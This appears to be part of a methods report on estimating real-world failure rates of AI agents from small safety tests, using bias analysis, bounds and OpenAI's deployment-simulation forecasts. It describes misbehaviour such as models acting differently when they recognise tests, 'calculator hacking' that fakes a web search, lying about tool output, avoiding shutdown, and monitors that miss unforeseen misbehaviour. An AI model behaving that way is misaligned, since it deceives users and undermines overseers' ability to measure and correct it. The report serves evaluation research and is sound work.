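| Milestones | The task and the order of its steps | Ability to start the agent partway through | Too low if other routes exist |
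| Expert best-of-N | The task | Ranked actions at each step, and an expert | Far too low |

Of the methods described here, only the milestone and expert methods have been tried on language-model agents that use tools over many steps, and those trials measured success at ordinary tasks. Jones and colleagues tested "misaligned actions", such as avoiding shutdown, with multiple-choice questions, and caution that the answers may not match what a model does in open-ended situations. Schwarzer and Niekum's agent took many steps, but it was a small network that only had to navigate a grid. Pernice and Aranguri suggest that their method would work for longer conversations but didn't test this.

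Methods that amplify failures are likely to work less well on long runs. If an unsafe version makes each of 1,000 words in a run just 1% more likely, the run's weight is 1 ÷ 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1/21,000. Such small differences can leave a few runs with nearly all the weight, and the estimate then depends on whether the testers happened to sample them. Schwarzer and Niekum also raise a safety problem with any method that deliberately causes severe failures. An agent made more dangerous for testing could do real damage during the test if its tools reach real systems.

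## What can be done when the size of a bias is unknown?

Almost every correction so far needs a number from outside the test results, such as the grader's specificity, the share of pressure situations in real use or the effect of awareness on behaviour. Testers often have only a poor estimate of that number, or none. They can still assume a value, calculate the resulting failure rate, and repeat this with other values. Epidemiologists call this quantitative bias analysis.

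### How quantitative bias analysis works

*Good practices for quantitative bias analysis* (Lash, Fox and colleagues, 2014) sets out the usual procedure. The analyst names a bias, writes a formula that connects the biased result to the true one, chooses plausible values for the bias parameters and recomputes the result. The corrected result always depends on the chosen values. For example, if the specificity is 0.95, the rate is 13.3%.

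An early use concerned smoking. Some critics claimed that a genetic factor made people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer. Cornfield and colleagues calculated that such a factor would need effects at least as large as smoking's apparent effect on lung cancer, which was implausible.

Bias analysis can also weaken a finding. More than a dozen studies had linked electromagnetic fields in homes to childhood leukaemia, with a pooled relative risk estimated at between 1.3 and 2.3. After analysts allowed for plausible biases, the range easily included no effect. Lash and colleagues conclude that the pooled estimate deserved less weight in decisions about costly measures such as moving power lines.

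Those examples concern links between a cause and a disease, but the method also works for a simple rate or count. *Substantial underestimation of SARS-CoV-2 infection in the United States* used it to correct the number of known coronavirus infections for bias in who got tested and for errors in the tests. An agent's failure rate can be biased in much the same way, by how the scenarios were selected and by the grader's errors.

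Analysts can choose the parameter values in three ways:

- **Single values.** Each parameter gets one value, and the formula gives one corrected rate. This is quick, but it doesn't show how much the result depends on the choice.
- **A grid.** Each parameter gets several values, and the analyst calculates the rate for every combination. A grid shows which parameters matter, but not how likely each combination is.
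- **Random draws.** Each parameter gets a probability distribution. A computer draws a value from each, calculates the rate and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives a range that reflects uncertainty about the parameters, and the analyst can add sampling error to each draw.

None of these covers a bias that nobody has thought of. MacLehose, Ahern and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Making Assumptions in Bias Analysis*, note that plausible values are hard to specify when the source of the bias is unknown.

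### Why the last error comes off first

Lash and colleagues advise correcting biases in reverse order, starting with the one that arose last. Each correction formula describes how one error changed the data, so it works only after the analyst has removed any later errors.

In the invented test, the testers chose the mix of scenarios. The agent then ran them and may have recognised that it was in a test, and the grader made mistakes when it judged the runs. The testers should therefore correct for these biases in reverse order, starting with the grader's mistakes, then the agent's awareness, and then the mix of scenarios.

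Suppose the evaluators believe that the agent's awareness of being tested halved the failure rate in the pressure scenarios. With a specificity of 0.95, the grader correction turns the observed 23.3% into 24.4%, and doubling that gives 48.9%. If they doubled the observed rate first, they would get 46.7%, which the grader correction would turn into 55.6%. This is too high because it also doubles the grader's false alarms, which the agent's awareness doesn't affect.

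Reweighting the scenarios before or after the grader correction gives the same failure rate if the grader has the same error rates in both strata and no corrected rate is negative. With a specificity of 0.93 and a pressure share of 1%, however, the reweighted flag rate is 6.8%, which is below the 7% expected from false alarms alone, so the corrected rate would be set to zero. Correcting each stratum before reweighting keeps the failures in the pressure scenarios and gives a rate of 0.2%.

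The right order of corrections depends on how the testers collected the data. If they took runs from a usage log because an automatic monitor had flagged them, the selection happened after the monitor's mistakes, so they would need to correct for the selection first.

### One set of runs, two very different rates

With the sensitivity at 0.80, the combined formula for the invented test is:

overall rate = pressure share × awareness factor × pressure rate + (1 − pressure share) × routine rate

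The pressure and routine rates are those after the grader correction. The awareness factor is the number by which the testers multiply the pressure rate, so a factor of 1 means no correction. The table works through two sets of assumptions:

| Step (invented test) | Low set | High set |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Pressure rate after grader correction | 22.4% | 27.4% |
| Routine rate after grader correction | 0% (set to zero from −0.5%) | 6.0% |
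| Awareness factor | 1 | 2 |
| Pressure rate after awareness correction | 22.4% | 54.7% |
| Pressure share of real use | 1% | 3% |
| Overall rate | 0.2% | 7.4% |

The same 120 runs support both results, and both sets of assumptions are plausible. In the calibration set described earlier, the grader left 76 of 80 harmless runs unflagged, which gives a Wilson interval of about 0.88 to 0.98 for its specificity. A tester who hoped for a failure rate below 1% could defend a specificity of 0.93, and a critic could defend 0.98 equally well.

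To see which parameter matters most, the testers can start from a specificity of 0.95, a pressure share of 1% and no awareness correction, which together give 2.4%, and change one parameter at a time:

| Parameter (invented test) | Values tried | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.93 to 0.98 | 0.2% to 6.2% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 to 0.70 | 2.2% to 2.8% |
| Pressure share | 1% to 3% | 2.4% to 2.9% |
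| Awareness factor | 1 to 2 | 2.4% to 2.7% |

Specificity matters far more than the rest because it largely decides whether the four routine flags count as failures or false alarms.

People would have to label roughly 3,000 harmless runs to measure specificity well enough to keep its contribution to the error within about one percentage point either way. Reading all 60 routine runs would take much less work, but if people found one real failure, the Wilson interval for the failure rate in routine runs would still be 0.3% to 8.9%.

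The effect of awareness is the hardest parameter to measure, but it barely changes the overall failure rate when pressure situations make up only 1% of use. If they made up 20%, doubling their failure rate would add 4.9 percentage points to the overall rate.

Changing one parameter at a time can hide how the parameters combine. Raising the pressure share to 3% adds 0.4 points and doubling the pressure rate adds 0.2, but doing both adds 1.2, because the doubled rate then applies to three times as many situations. In *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference*, Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues (2026) warn that analysing biases separately can mislead in this way. They studied whether breastfeeding affects childhood asthma, using data with several possible sources of bias, including inaccurate reports by parents and families dropping out. Their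 simulations support correcting for all the biases together.

Testers can also work backwards from a decision. Suppose a company would not release the invented agent if its failure rate were above 5%. With a pressure share of 1% and no awareness correction, the rate passes 5% when the specificity is above 0.970. Testers then have to judge whether the grader could be that good, and the calibration set can't rule it out. Lash and colleagues consider this approach useful mainly when only one bias is in doubt. They also warn that knowing which value would change the conclusion can affect how plausible people find that value.

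### Drawing the parameters at random

A grid gives the extreme results as much prominence as the others. Random draws avoid this, but they require a distribution for each parameter. Suppose the testers treat all values as equally likely for specificities from 0.93 to 0.98, pressure shares from 1% to 3%, and awareness factors from 1 to 2. The median overall rate is then about 3.6%, and 95% of the draws give a rate between about 0.5% and 6.6%.

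Lash and colleagues call such flat distributions "exceptionally unrealistic". Here, a specificity of 0.929 would be impossible, while 0.931 would be as likely as 0.95. They suggest distributions that taper towards the ends, such as a triangular one. They also recommend checking how the result changes with the centre and spread of each distribution, since these can affect it greatly.

Parameters that are likely to rise and fall together should not be drawn independently, because independent draws would produce many unlikely combinations. For example, a grader with high specificity on pressure runs probably has high specificity on routine runs too. The calculation above uses the same specificity for both, which may assume too close a link.

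About 7% of the draws have a specificity below 0.933, so they give a negative routine rate. Lash and colleagues say that discarding a small share of impossible results may do little harm, provided the analyst reports how many there were and why they arose. Discarding them here would raise the lower end of the range from about 0.5% to 0.8%.

Discarding the negative rates would also rule out the reasonable possibility that there were no routine failures. A grader with a specificity of 0.93 would flag 4.2 of 60 harmless runs on average, and the testers saw four flags. Setting the negative rates to zero is therefore better than discarding them. A full Bayesian model avoids the problem by allowing only failure rates between 0 and 1 from the start.

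The range of 0.5% to 6.6% leaves out sampling error. Earlier, with the parameters held fixed, sampling error in the routine scenarios alone gave a range of about 0.2% to 15%. According to Lash and colleagues, bias analysis may be unnecessary when sampling error already prevents a study from distinguishing between the possibilities that matter. This arguably applies to the invented test if the question is whether the rate is 1% or 10%. The analysis still helps in deciding what to measure next, and it becomes necessary once someone quotes 2.4% in support of a release.

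### Manski's bounds

When some outcomes are unknown, an analyst can allow them to take any possible value and report the resulting range. The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind. The worst-case bounds for excluded runs, described earlier, are one example.

Testers can also use the bounds in place of the awareness factor. Suppose again that the invented agent voiced awareness in half of the pressure runs, and that its failure rate in the other half was 38.9%. If the testers assume nothing about how it would have acted in the aware runs had it believed they were real, the pressure rate could be anywhere from 19.4% to 69.4%. The low end applies if it would have failed in none of those runs, and the high end if it would have failed in all of them. The testers can narrow the range by adding an assumption they are willing to defend. For example, if they assume that awareness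 never makes this agent more likely to fail, the lower bound rises to 24.4%, the rate already estimated for all the pressure runs.

A wide range for one parameter can still give a narrow range for the overall failure rate. If pressure situations make up 1% of use and the routine failure rate is 2.2%, the bounds of 19.4% and 69.4% on the pressure rate give an overall rate between 2.4% and 2.9%. Even if the pressure rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, the overall rate would be between 2.2% and 3.2%. But if the agent may also have silently recognised the routine runs as tests, the bounds for the routine rate become 0% to 100% as well, and the overall rate could be almost anywhere in that range.

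In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (February 2026), Srivastava and Sah propose applying Manski's bounds to databases of AI incidents to estimate how much more often failures cause harm when a system acts with less human oversight. These databases mostly capture events that attract attention, so an estimate based only on reported cases may be wrong. They would instead report a range that widens with the share of incidents that go unreported.

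The range of possible values can widen quickly when incidents go unreported. Suppose a database lists 100 incidents, 60 of which involved highly automated systems. If another 100 incidents went unreported, the true share could be anywhere from 30% (60 of 200) to 80% (160 of 200).

Srivastava and Sah have not applied the bounds to real data. Doing so would require an estimate of how many incidents go unreported, a bias parameter that nobody has measured well. They also point out that turning incident counts into rates requires knowing how many systems are in use.

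*A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) argues that bounds that assume very little are often too wide to help with a decision, and offers a compromise for medical models trained on unrepresentative patients. The method reweights the data by the causes of selection that can be observed in the wider population, such as income, and assumes the worst only about the other causes. It also needs averages and variances from the wider population. If a usage log showed how often people set deadlines but not how often the agent hit a permission limit, agent testers could try reweighting by deadlines and assuming the worst about permission limits. The published trials used simulated and medical data, so it is unclear how tight the bounds would be for agents.

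### When should experts supply the numbers?

Testers who can't measure a parameter may ask an expert for a correction factor or a prior distribution. This helps most when the expert only has to rule out extreme values. Someone who has read hundreds of agent transcripts may be confident that a grader misses fewer than nine in ten failures. If the conclusion is the same for every value the expert considers possible, the exact value matters little.

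A single correction factor can hide several judgements. An expert who doubles the pressure rate to correct for awareness could mean that the agent recognised half of the tests and never failed in those, or that it recognised more of them and sometimes failed anyway. Readers can't tell which the expert meant, or compare it with evidence about voiced awareness, unless the testers state both the share of tests recognised and the failure rate in those tests. A multiplier can also give impossible results, since doubling a rate of 60% gives 120%.

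Prior distributions have a similar problem. Lash and colleagues give the example of an expert who believes that a test's false-positive rate is between 5% and 20%. If the expert's uncertainty follows a bell curve on a log-odds scale, the central estimate is about 10%. For the invented grader, that gives an overall failure rate of about 0.2%. A second expert who answered 1% to 5% would have a central estimate of about 2.3%, which gives a failure rate of 5.9%. The two failure rates differ by a factor of about 30 only because the experts' opinions differ.

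A narrow guess is worse than a wide one because it makes the result look precise. If the testers draw specificity from between 0.945 and 0.955 instead of 0.93 and 0.98, and change nothing else, the range for the overall rate shrinks from 0.5%–6.6% to about 2.1%–3.8%, even though they have no new evidence. If the true specificity were 0.98, every combination of pressure share and awareness factor they considered would give a rate above 6%, far outside the narrower range.

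Experts tend to be overconfident, and Lash and colleagues list other common problems, such as selective reading, wishful thinking and overrating one's own studies. They doubt that asking experts directly gives reliably accurate values, and recommend that analysts examine the published evidence themselves. Where possible, they would spend a substantial part of a study's budget on measuring the biases, even if this makes the main sample smaller. For agent tests, that means paying for fewer runs and more human labels.

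*A systematic review of quantitative bias analysis* (2021) found that applications of the method were rare, though becoming more common, even in a field with decades of experience. In *Bias Analysis Gone Bad* (2021), Lash, Ahern and colleagues argue that unfamiliarity with the method leaves room for misuse, which they think is mostly unintentional. Testers can reduce this risk by writing down their parameter values and their reasons for choosing them before calculating the corrected rate, and by publishing every combination they tried.

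### Stating only the direction

Testers who know the direction of a bias but not its size can report only the direction. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (Choi and Kwon, May 2026) does this for its language-model grader. Choi and Kwon gave models scenarios in which new information makes the usually safe action harmful. In one type of case, a process on a file server looks routine until it emerges that the files are being encrypted, so waiting is no longer safe. The grader then read 121 failed answers and recorded, among other things, whether the model had dismissed the new information as fabricated or manipulative.

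The grader found such distrust in 67% of 21 failed answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, but in only 3% of 73 from nine other models. One of the researchers checked 12 answers and disagreed with the grader on one, in which it had mistaken the model's remark about the scenario's framing for distrust. Claude makes such remarks more often than the other models, so this kind of mistake would inflate its rate the most. Choi and Kwon therefore describe Claude's lead as an upper bound and don't try to correct it.

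Claude's rate still looks higher than the other models'. The 95% interval for the other models ends at 9%, and Claude's rate would fall to about that level only if 12 of its 14 flags were wrong. But the evidence for the direction of the bias is weak, since it comes from one disagreement in 12 answers. Calling Claude's measured rate an "upper bound" is also too strong, because the grader may have missed some cases of distrust, and with only 21 answers, the 95% interval extends to 83%.

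The same grader had made larger errors when judging whether a model refused by appealing to a moral principle. It found such appeals in 57% of Claude's failed answers with loose instructions and in 19% with stricter ones. If it had overcounted distrust by the same factor of three, Claude's rate would be about 22%, still well above 3%. A rough calculation like this makes a claim about direction more convincing because it shows that the conclusion would hold even if the bias were large.

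Sometimes even the direction of a bias is uncertain. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses METR's data from repeated runs to examine whether an agent's risk of failing rises or falls during a task. The analysis depends on estimates of how long each task takes a human, and the size of the errors in those estimates can't be determined from the data. The paper therefore runs a sensitivity analysis with different error sizes and does not claim to correct for the errors.

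If each recorded time is the true time plus random noise, the error would bias the results against the paper's main finding, making it conservative. That finding is that the risk does not simply stay level or fall for five leading models. If the true times instead scatter randomly around the recorded ones, the error has no such effect. Running some kinds of task more often than others may also cause bias, but the analysis can't establish a general direction for it.

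Knowing the direction of each bias is most useful when all the important biases push the same way. In the invented test, false alarms and the large share of pressure scenarios make the observed 15% higher than the rate in real use, while missed failures and test awareness probably make it too low. To tell whether 15% is too high overall, the testers need at least a rough estimate of each bias's size. Every combination of values tried above gives a rate below 8%, so 15% is probably too high, unless test awareness also hid failures in the routine runs.

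## Do predicted rates match what happens after release?

The best way to check a corrected rate is to compare it with how often the agent fails once people are using it. Outside testers can rarely do this because developers keep their usage records private. The most detailed public comparison appears to come from OpenAI, which predicted how often new models would misbehave in ChatGPT conversations and then measured how often they did.

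OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, mostly replaces small scripted tests. It uses real conversations instead of written scenarios, so it needs no separate estimate of how common each situation is. But in the same study, OpenAI also tried to predict the same rates from deliberately hard prompts, which tests the kind of correction a scripted test needs.

### How deployment simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

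1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have a grader label the replies for each listed kind. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare the two rates.

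The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They kept only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files. The grader, GPT-5, looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the rest were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the output of a tool.

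### Correcting the scores on hard prompts

The hard prompts are real ones that made earlier OpenAI models misbehave. GPT-5.4 failed on 5.7% of those about hate, but the grader flagged 0.039% of its real replies for hate, almost 150 times lower.

To turn a hard-prompt score into a forecast, the researchers fitted a straight line for each category:

log(production rate) = α × log(failure rate on hard prompts) + β

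The researchers estimated the line's parameters, α and β, from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, whose production rates they already knew, and then used GPT-5.4's score to predict its production rate. If α is 1, the production rate is a fixed fraction of the hard-prompt rate. The line corrects for prompt choice, test awareness and grading differences without measuring each one separately. It works only if their combined effect follows the same pattern in the new model as in the old ones.

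Three models are very few for estimating two numbers. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the failure rate on hard sexual prompts fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, while the rate in production rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies. The fitted line therefore slopes the wrong way, with an α of about −1. GPT-5.4 failed on 6.7% of the hard prompts, so the line predicted that the production rate would fall to 53.9, but it rose to 110.2.

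A second rival forecast simply assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The table compares all three forecasts for the nine categories that have hard prompts:

| Category (GPT-5.4) | Failed hard prompts | Line from hard prompts, per 100,000 | Simulation, per 100,000 | No change, per 100,000 | Production rate, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 53.9 | 92.1 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
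| Harassment | 21.0% | 47.6 | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 18.6 | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 23.7 | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 12.1 | 11.5 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content with minors | 3.4% | 6.6 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.7 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 |

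### Did the simulation predict the right direction?

A developer deciding whether to release a model may mainly want to know which problems will get worse. Nine categories across three releases give 27 changes to predict, and in 13 of these the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of those 13 changes (92%), and the hard prompts did so for seven (54%). Over all 27 changes, the simulation was right on 20 and the hard prompts on 16.

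Three of the hard prompts' six misses were on extremism. No model failed on any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change each time, which counted as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the hard prompts in seven, but even the full 13 cases are too few to say how much better the simulation did. Including the categories without hard prompts, the simulation's accuracy on large changes was 84%.

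### How close were the predicted rates?

Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the 60 pairs of predicted and production rates have a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 6.7 or 15 per 100,000.

The high correlation is weak evidence that the simulation predicts well. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always common and others always rare, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate with the outcome. Across GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes no change. The median error is about a factor of 1.5 for both.

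The researchers' main test scored each forecast by how improbable it made the outcome. If the grader flagged K of N real replies and the forecast was p, the score is:

score = −[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] ÷ N

Lower scores are better. The simulation scored lower than no change in 11 of 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse. It scored lower than the line from hard prompts in six of nine categories and had a better average.

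Common kinds of misbehaviour affect the average most. The simulation predicted 127 fabricated facts per 100,000 replies, but the production rate was 322, so GPT-5.2's rate of 268 would have been a much better guess. For lying about tools, the simulation's prediction of 198 was very close to the production rate of 207, while GPT-5.2's rate was only 65. These two results almost cancel out in the average.

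Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation's prediction was closer than an assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This helps explain the overall result, but it is weak support for the method. An assumption of no change is bound to do badly on categories picked because they changed, and nobody knows before release which categories those will be.

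### Which forecasts came before the outcomes?

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers publicly registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. OpenAI's summary calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts "pre-registered", so readers could easily assume they were all made before release.

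Once they had seen the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in the rival forecasts. One was an error in the code for the hard-prompt line. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both mistakes had made the simulation look better than it was. The table gives p-values for each version, where a p-value is the chance of a lead at least this large if neither forecast were really better:

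| Version of the analysis | Simulation against no change | Simulation against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts made before release did not clearly beat either alternative. The final lead over hard prompts is only narrowly significant at the usual 0.05 level, and Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmatory because they corrected the data after seeing the outcomes. They deserve credit for publishing all three versions, since the April figures alone would give too favourable a view.

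### The worst miss

The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum but acts as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the production rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the simulation predicted a steep fall, but the behaviour became about three times as common.

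To find the cause, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. This splits the error into two factors:

forecast ÷ production rate = traffic factor × environment factor

The traffic factor compares GPT-5.4's simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations with its simulated rate on its own conversations. It measures how much the change in what people asked mattered. The environment factor compares GPT-5.4's simulated rate on its own conversations with its production rate, and measures how well the simulation reproduced ChatGPT. If the simulation had reproduced ChatGPT perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The simulated environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking error.

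The researchers suspect that the main problem was generating replies with different software from ChatGPT's, and say they have since fixed this. If they are right, later forecasts should have fewer very large errors. But the two sources of error can partly cancel out, so removing one could make some individual forecasts worse.

The traffic factor will be harder to remove. In the median category, the production rate varied more within a single release than between consecutive releases, although OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during that time. A forecast can only be right for a particular period, and the researchers think using the most recent conversations would help.

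### What agreement with production rates can't show

The researchers used the same grader before and after release. If the grader missed half of all failures, it would halve both the forecast and the measured production rate, and the two would still agree. The comparison therefore tests whether the simulation predicts the grader's flags, not whether those flags are correct.

False alarms are a particular concern at rates this low. The grader flagged 3.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies for self-harm. If it wrongly flagged one in every 50,000 harmless replies, more than half of those flags would be false. The forecast would still look accurate, because the grader would make the same mistakes in the simulation. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had checked for earlier system cards, but acknowledge that they may be imperfect.

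The simulation also can't measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI. Those still require methods for rare failures or tests designed to provoke them.

The researchers also ran an automatic search of GPT-5.4's real conversations for kinds of misalignment that weren't already on their list, and found none. They conclude that no such kind occurred more often than about once in 35,000 replies, assuming the search catches anything that appears at least ten times. Their only evidence for that assumption is that the search, run on a simulation of GPT-5.1, would have found calculator hacking before release. But calculator hacking was the most common misbehaviour in the study.

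### Are replayed conversations recognisable as tests?

Real conversations should give a model fewer signs that it is in a test. To check this, the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify complete records of its own behaviour as real use or a test. They also used monitors to search its reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how it is overseen or scored.

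| Measure (GPT-5.2) | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| Mentions an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% |

In the simulation, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of conversations as tests, and all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use. Some real users test the model informally or ask for help with school assignments, which explains many of the conversations GPT-5.2 classified as tests. A good simulation should keep these conversations because they are part of real use.

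In these results, replayed conversations look much more like real use than the traditional tests do, which removes a likely source of bias. It's still unclear how much test awareness changed the model's behaviour in the traditional tests. The model could often recognise those tests from obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The simulation was also an easy case because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, whereas a new model might notice that an older one had written the earlier replies.

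### Does it work for agents?

The ChatGPT forecasts cover one reply at a time. The new model continues a conversation the old model had with the user, so the simulation leaves out any problems the new model's own earlier replies would have caused. The researchers found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, but the omission could matter much more for an agent that takes hundreds of steps.

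Agents also act on files and websites that may have changed since the original task, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the very harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model write the tools' replies. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, and gave the second model four aids:

- the record of the original task, including its errors and failed connections
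- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and the replies to them
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 one real and one simulated ending to the same task and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% with all of them; guessing would give 50%. They had tuned both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so a different judge might still tell the endings apart. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, its rates of misbehaviour were similar to the real ones.

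The researchers then used the method to predict how GPT-5.5 would behave as a coding agent inside OpenAI, but they don't compare that prediction with what GPT-5.5 later did. Their results for agents show only that the simulation can roughly reproduce the rates of a model already in use.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that both models reached the second-highest severity level in 0.01% of these coding tasks and never reached the highest. OpenAI also tested the monitor that assigned these levels. On 21 real records that people had placed at the second-highest level, the monitor gave that level or higher 97.6% of the time, but on 63 borderline records only 69% of the time. When OpenAI removed a kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, to imitate one that nobody had foreseen, the monitor placed fewer than half of the serious cases at that level. The 0.01% rate could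 therefore be too low if GPT-5.5 misbehaves in new ways.

OpenAI used the same approach for GPT-6 Astra, in the replay of 54,218 coding tasks described earlier. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, Astra received roughly half as many high-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. A comparison like this is probably more reliable than either rate alone, because errors in the simulation and the monitor should affect both models similarly.

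### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside testers don't have OpenAI's records, so Williams and colleagues repeated the ChatGPT study with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The simulation still predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.

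Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either, and some kinds of dishonesty are hard to detect without it. The average error for the dishonesty categories was 2.5 when the grader could see the reasoning and 3.1 when it couldn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the analysis to five models. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with production rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. They were worst for the six categories most closely related to agents, such as lying about tools, where Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times those in other categories. This seems inconsistent with their average error of 3.6 for all the dishonesty categories, so they may have calculated the two figures differently. Old chatbot conversations are a poor basis for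 predicting how agents will behave, since few involve tools and about two-thirds contain at most two user messages.

### Later forecasts

OpenAI has kept publishing forecasts, but it has not yet checked them as thoroughly. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that the simulation had changed too much for a fair comparison between the GPT-5.5 forecasts and GPT-5.5's production rates. The harassment forecast fell from 56 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5 to 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI simulated both models with the new version, it found no significant difference in harassment, so most of that drop must come from the change in measurement.

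The newer simulation seems more realistic. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2. But this measures only the environment factor, and changes in what people ask can also make a forecast for a new model wrong.

No one seems to have independently replicated the results. Only developers have the production records, so for now the evidence comes almost entirely from one company testing its own method on its own chatbot.

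### What does this mean for small scripted tests?

The raw failure rates on hard prompts were far too high to use as estimates of production failure rates. In the seven categories where GPT-5.4 failed at least one prompt, they were about 60 to 1,200 times the production rate. Because this ratio varied so much, testers can't correct their own results with a single conversion factor from someone else's test.

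The fitted line did surprisingly well in those seven categories, where its forecasts were all within a factor of about 2.1 of the production rate. It was far off in the other two, where GPT-5.4 had no failures on the hard prompts. For non-violent wrongdoing, it predicted 0.7 per 100,000 when the production rate was 11.4. A line fitted to earlier models is therefore a poor guide to the production rate when a scripted test finds no failures.

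Testers who have production records for earlier versions of an agent could try the same correction. Suppose two earlier versions of the invented office agent had observed rates of 10% and 20% on the 12 scenarios, and the same grader flagged 0.5% and 1.0% of their real tasks. In both cases the production rate is one-twentieth of the test rate, so the new version's 15% becomes a predicted production rate of 0.75%, and the interval of 6.5% to 30.9% becomes about 0.3% to 1.5%.

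That range is too narrow because it treats the one-twentieth as exact. A line through two points always fits perfectly, so the fit would not show the testers how far off the line might be for a third version. The 0.75% is also a rate of flags, not of confirmed failures.

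## How should a rough corrected rate be reported?

The invented test produced an observed rate of 15%, a corrected rate of 13.3% for its own mix of scenarios and a rate of 2.4% for real use. All three come from the same 18 flags. A reader who sees only one can't tell what it estimates or how much it depends on assumptions.

### What a reader needs

Readers can check a corrected rate, or redo it with their own assumptions, if the testers give them:

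- the number of flagged runs and the number of runs counted, for each group of scenarios, with the reasons for any exclusions
- the target, including whose use it describes and which safeguards are on
- the corrected rate, next to the observed one
- each correction, with the value of its bias parameter and the source of that value
- the assumption that moves the result most, and how far it moves it

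The counts matter most, because readers can recalculate everything else from them. If someone later finds that the grader's specificity was 0.98, readers can use the counts for each group to correct the rate from 2.4% to 6.2%, which they couldn't do from the reported rate alone.

Stating the source of each value matters because readers can't otherwise tell whether a specificity of 0.95 was estimated from 80 labelled runs or guessed.

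### Separate ranges for chance and for assumptions

For the invented test, sampling error alone gives a range of about 0.2% to 15%, and varying the assumptions alone gives 0.2% to 7.4%. The testers should print both ranges because they mean different things. The first is a 95% interval from a method with roughly known coverage. The second has no coverage and shows only what follows from the values the testers thought plausible. New routine scenarios would narrow the first range, and more human labels would narrow the second.

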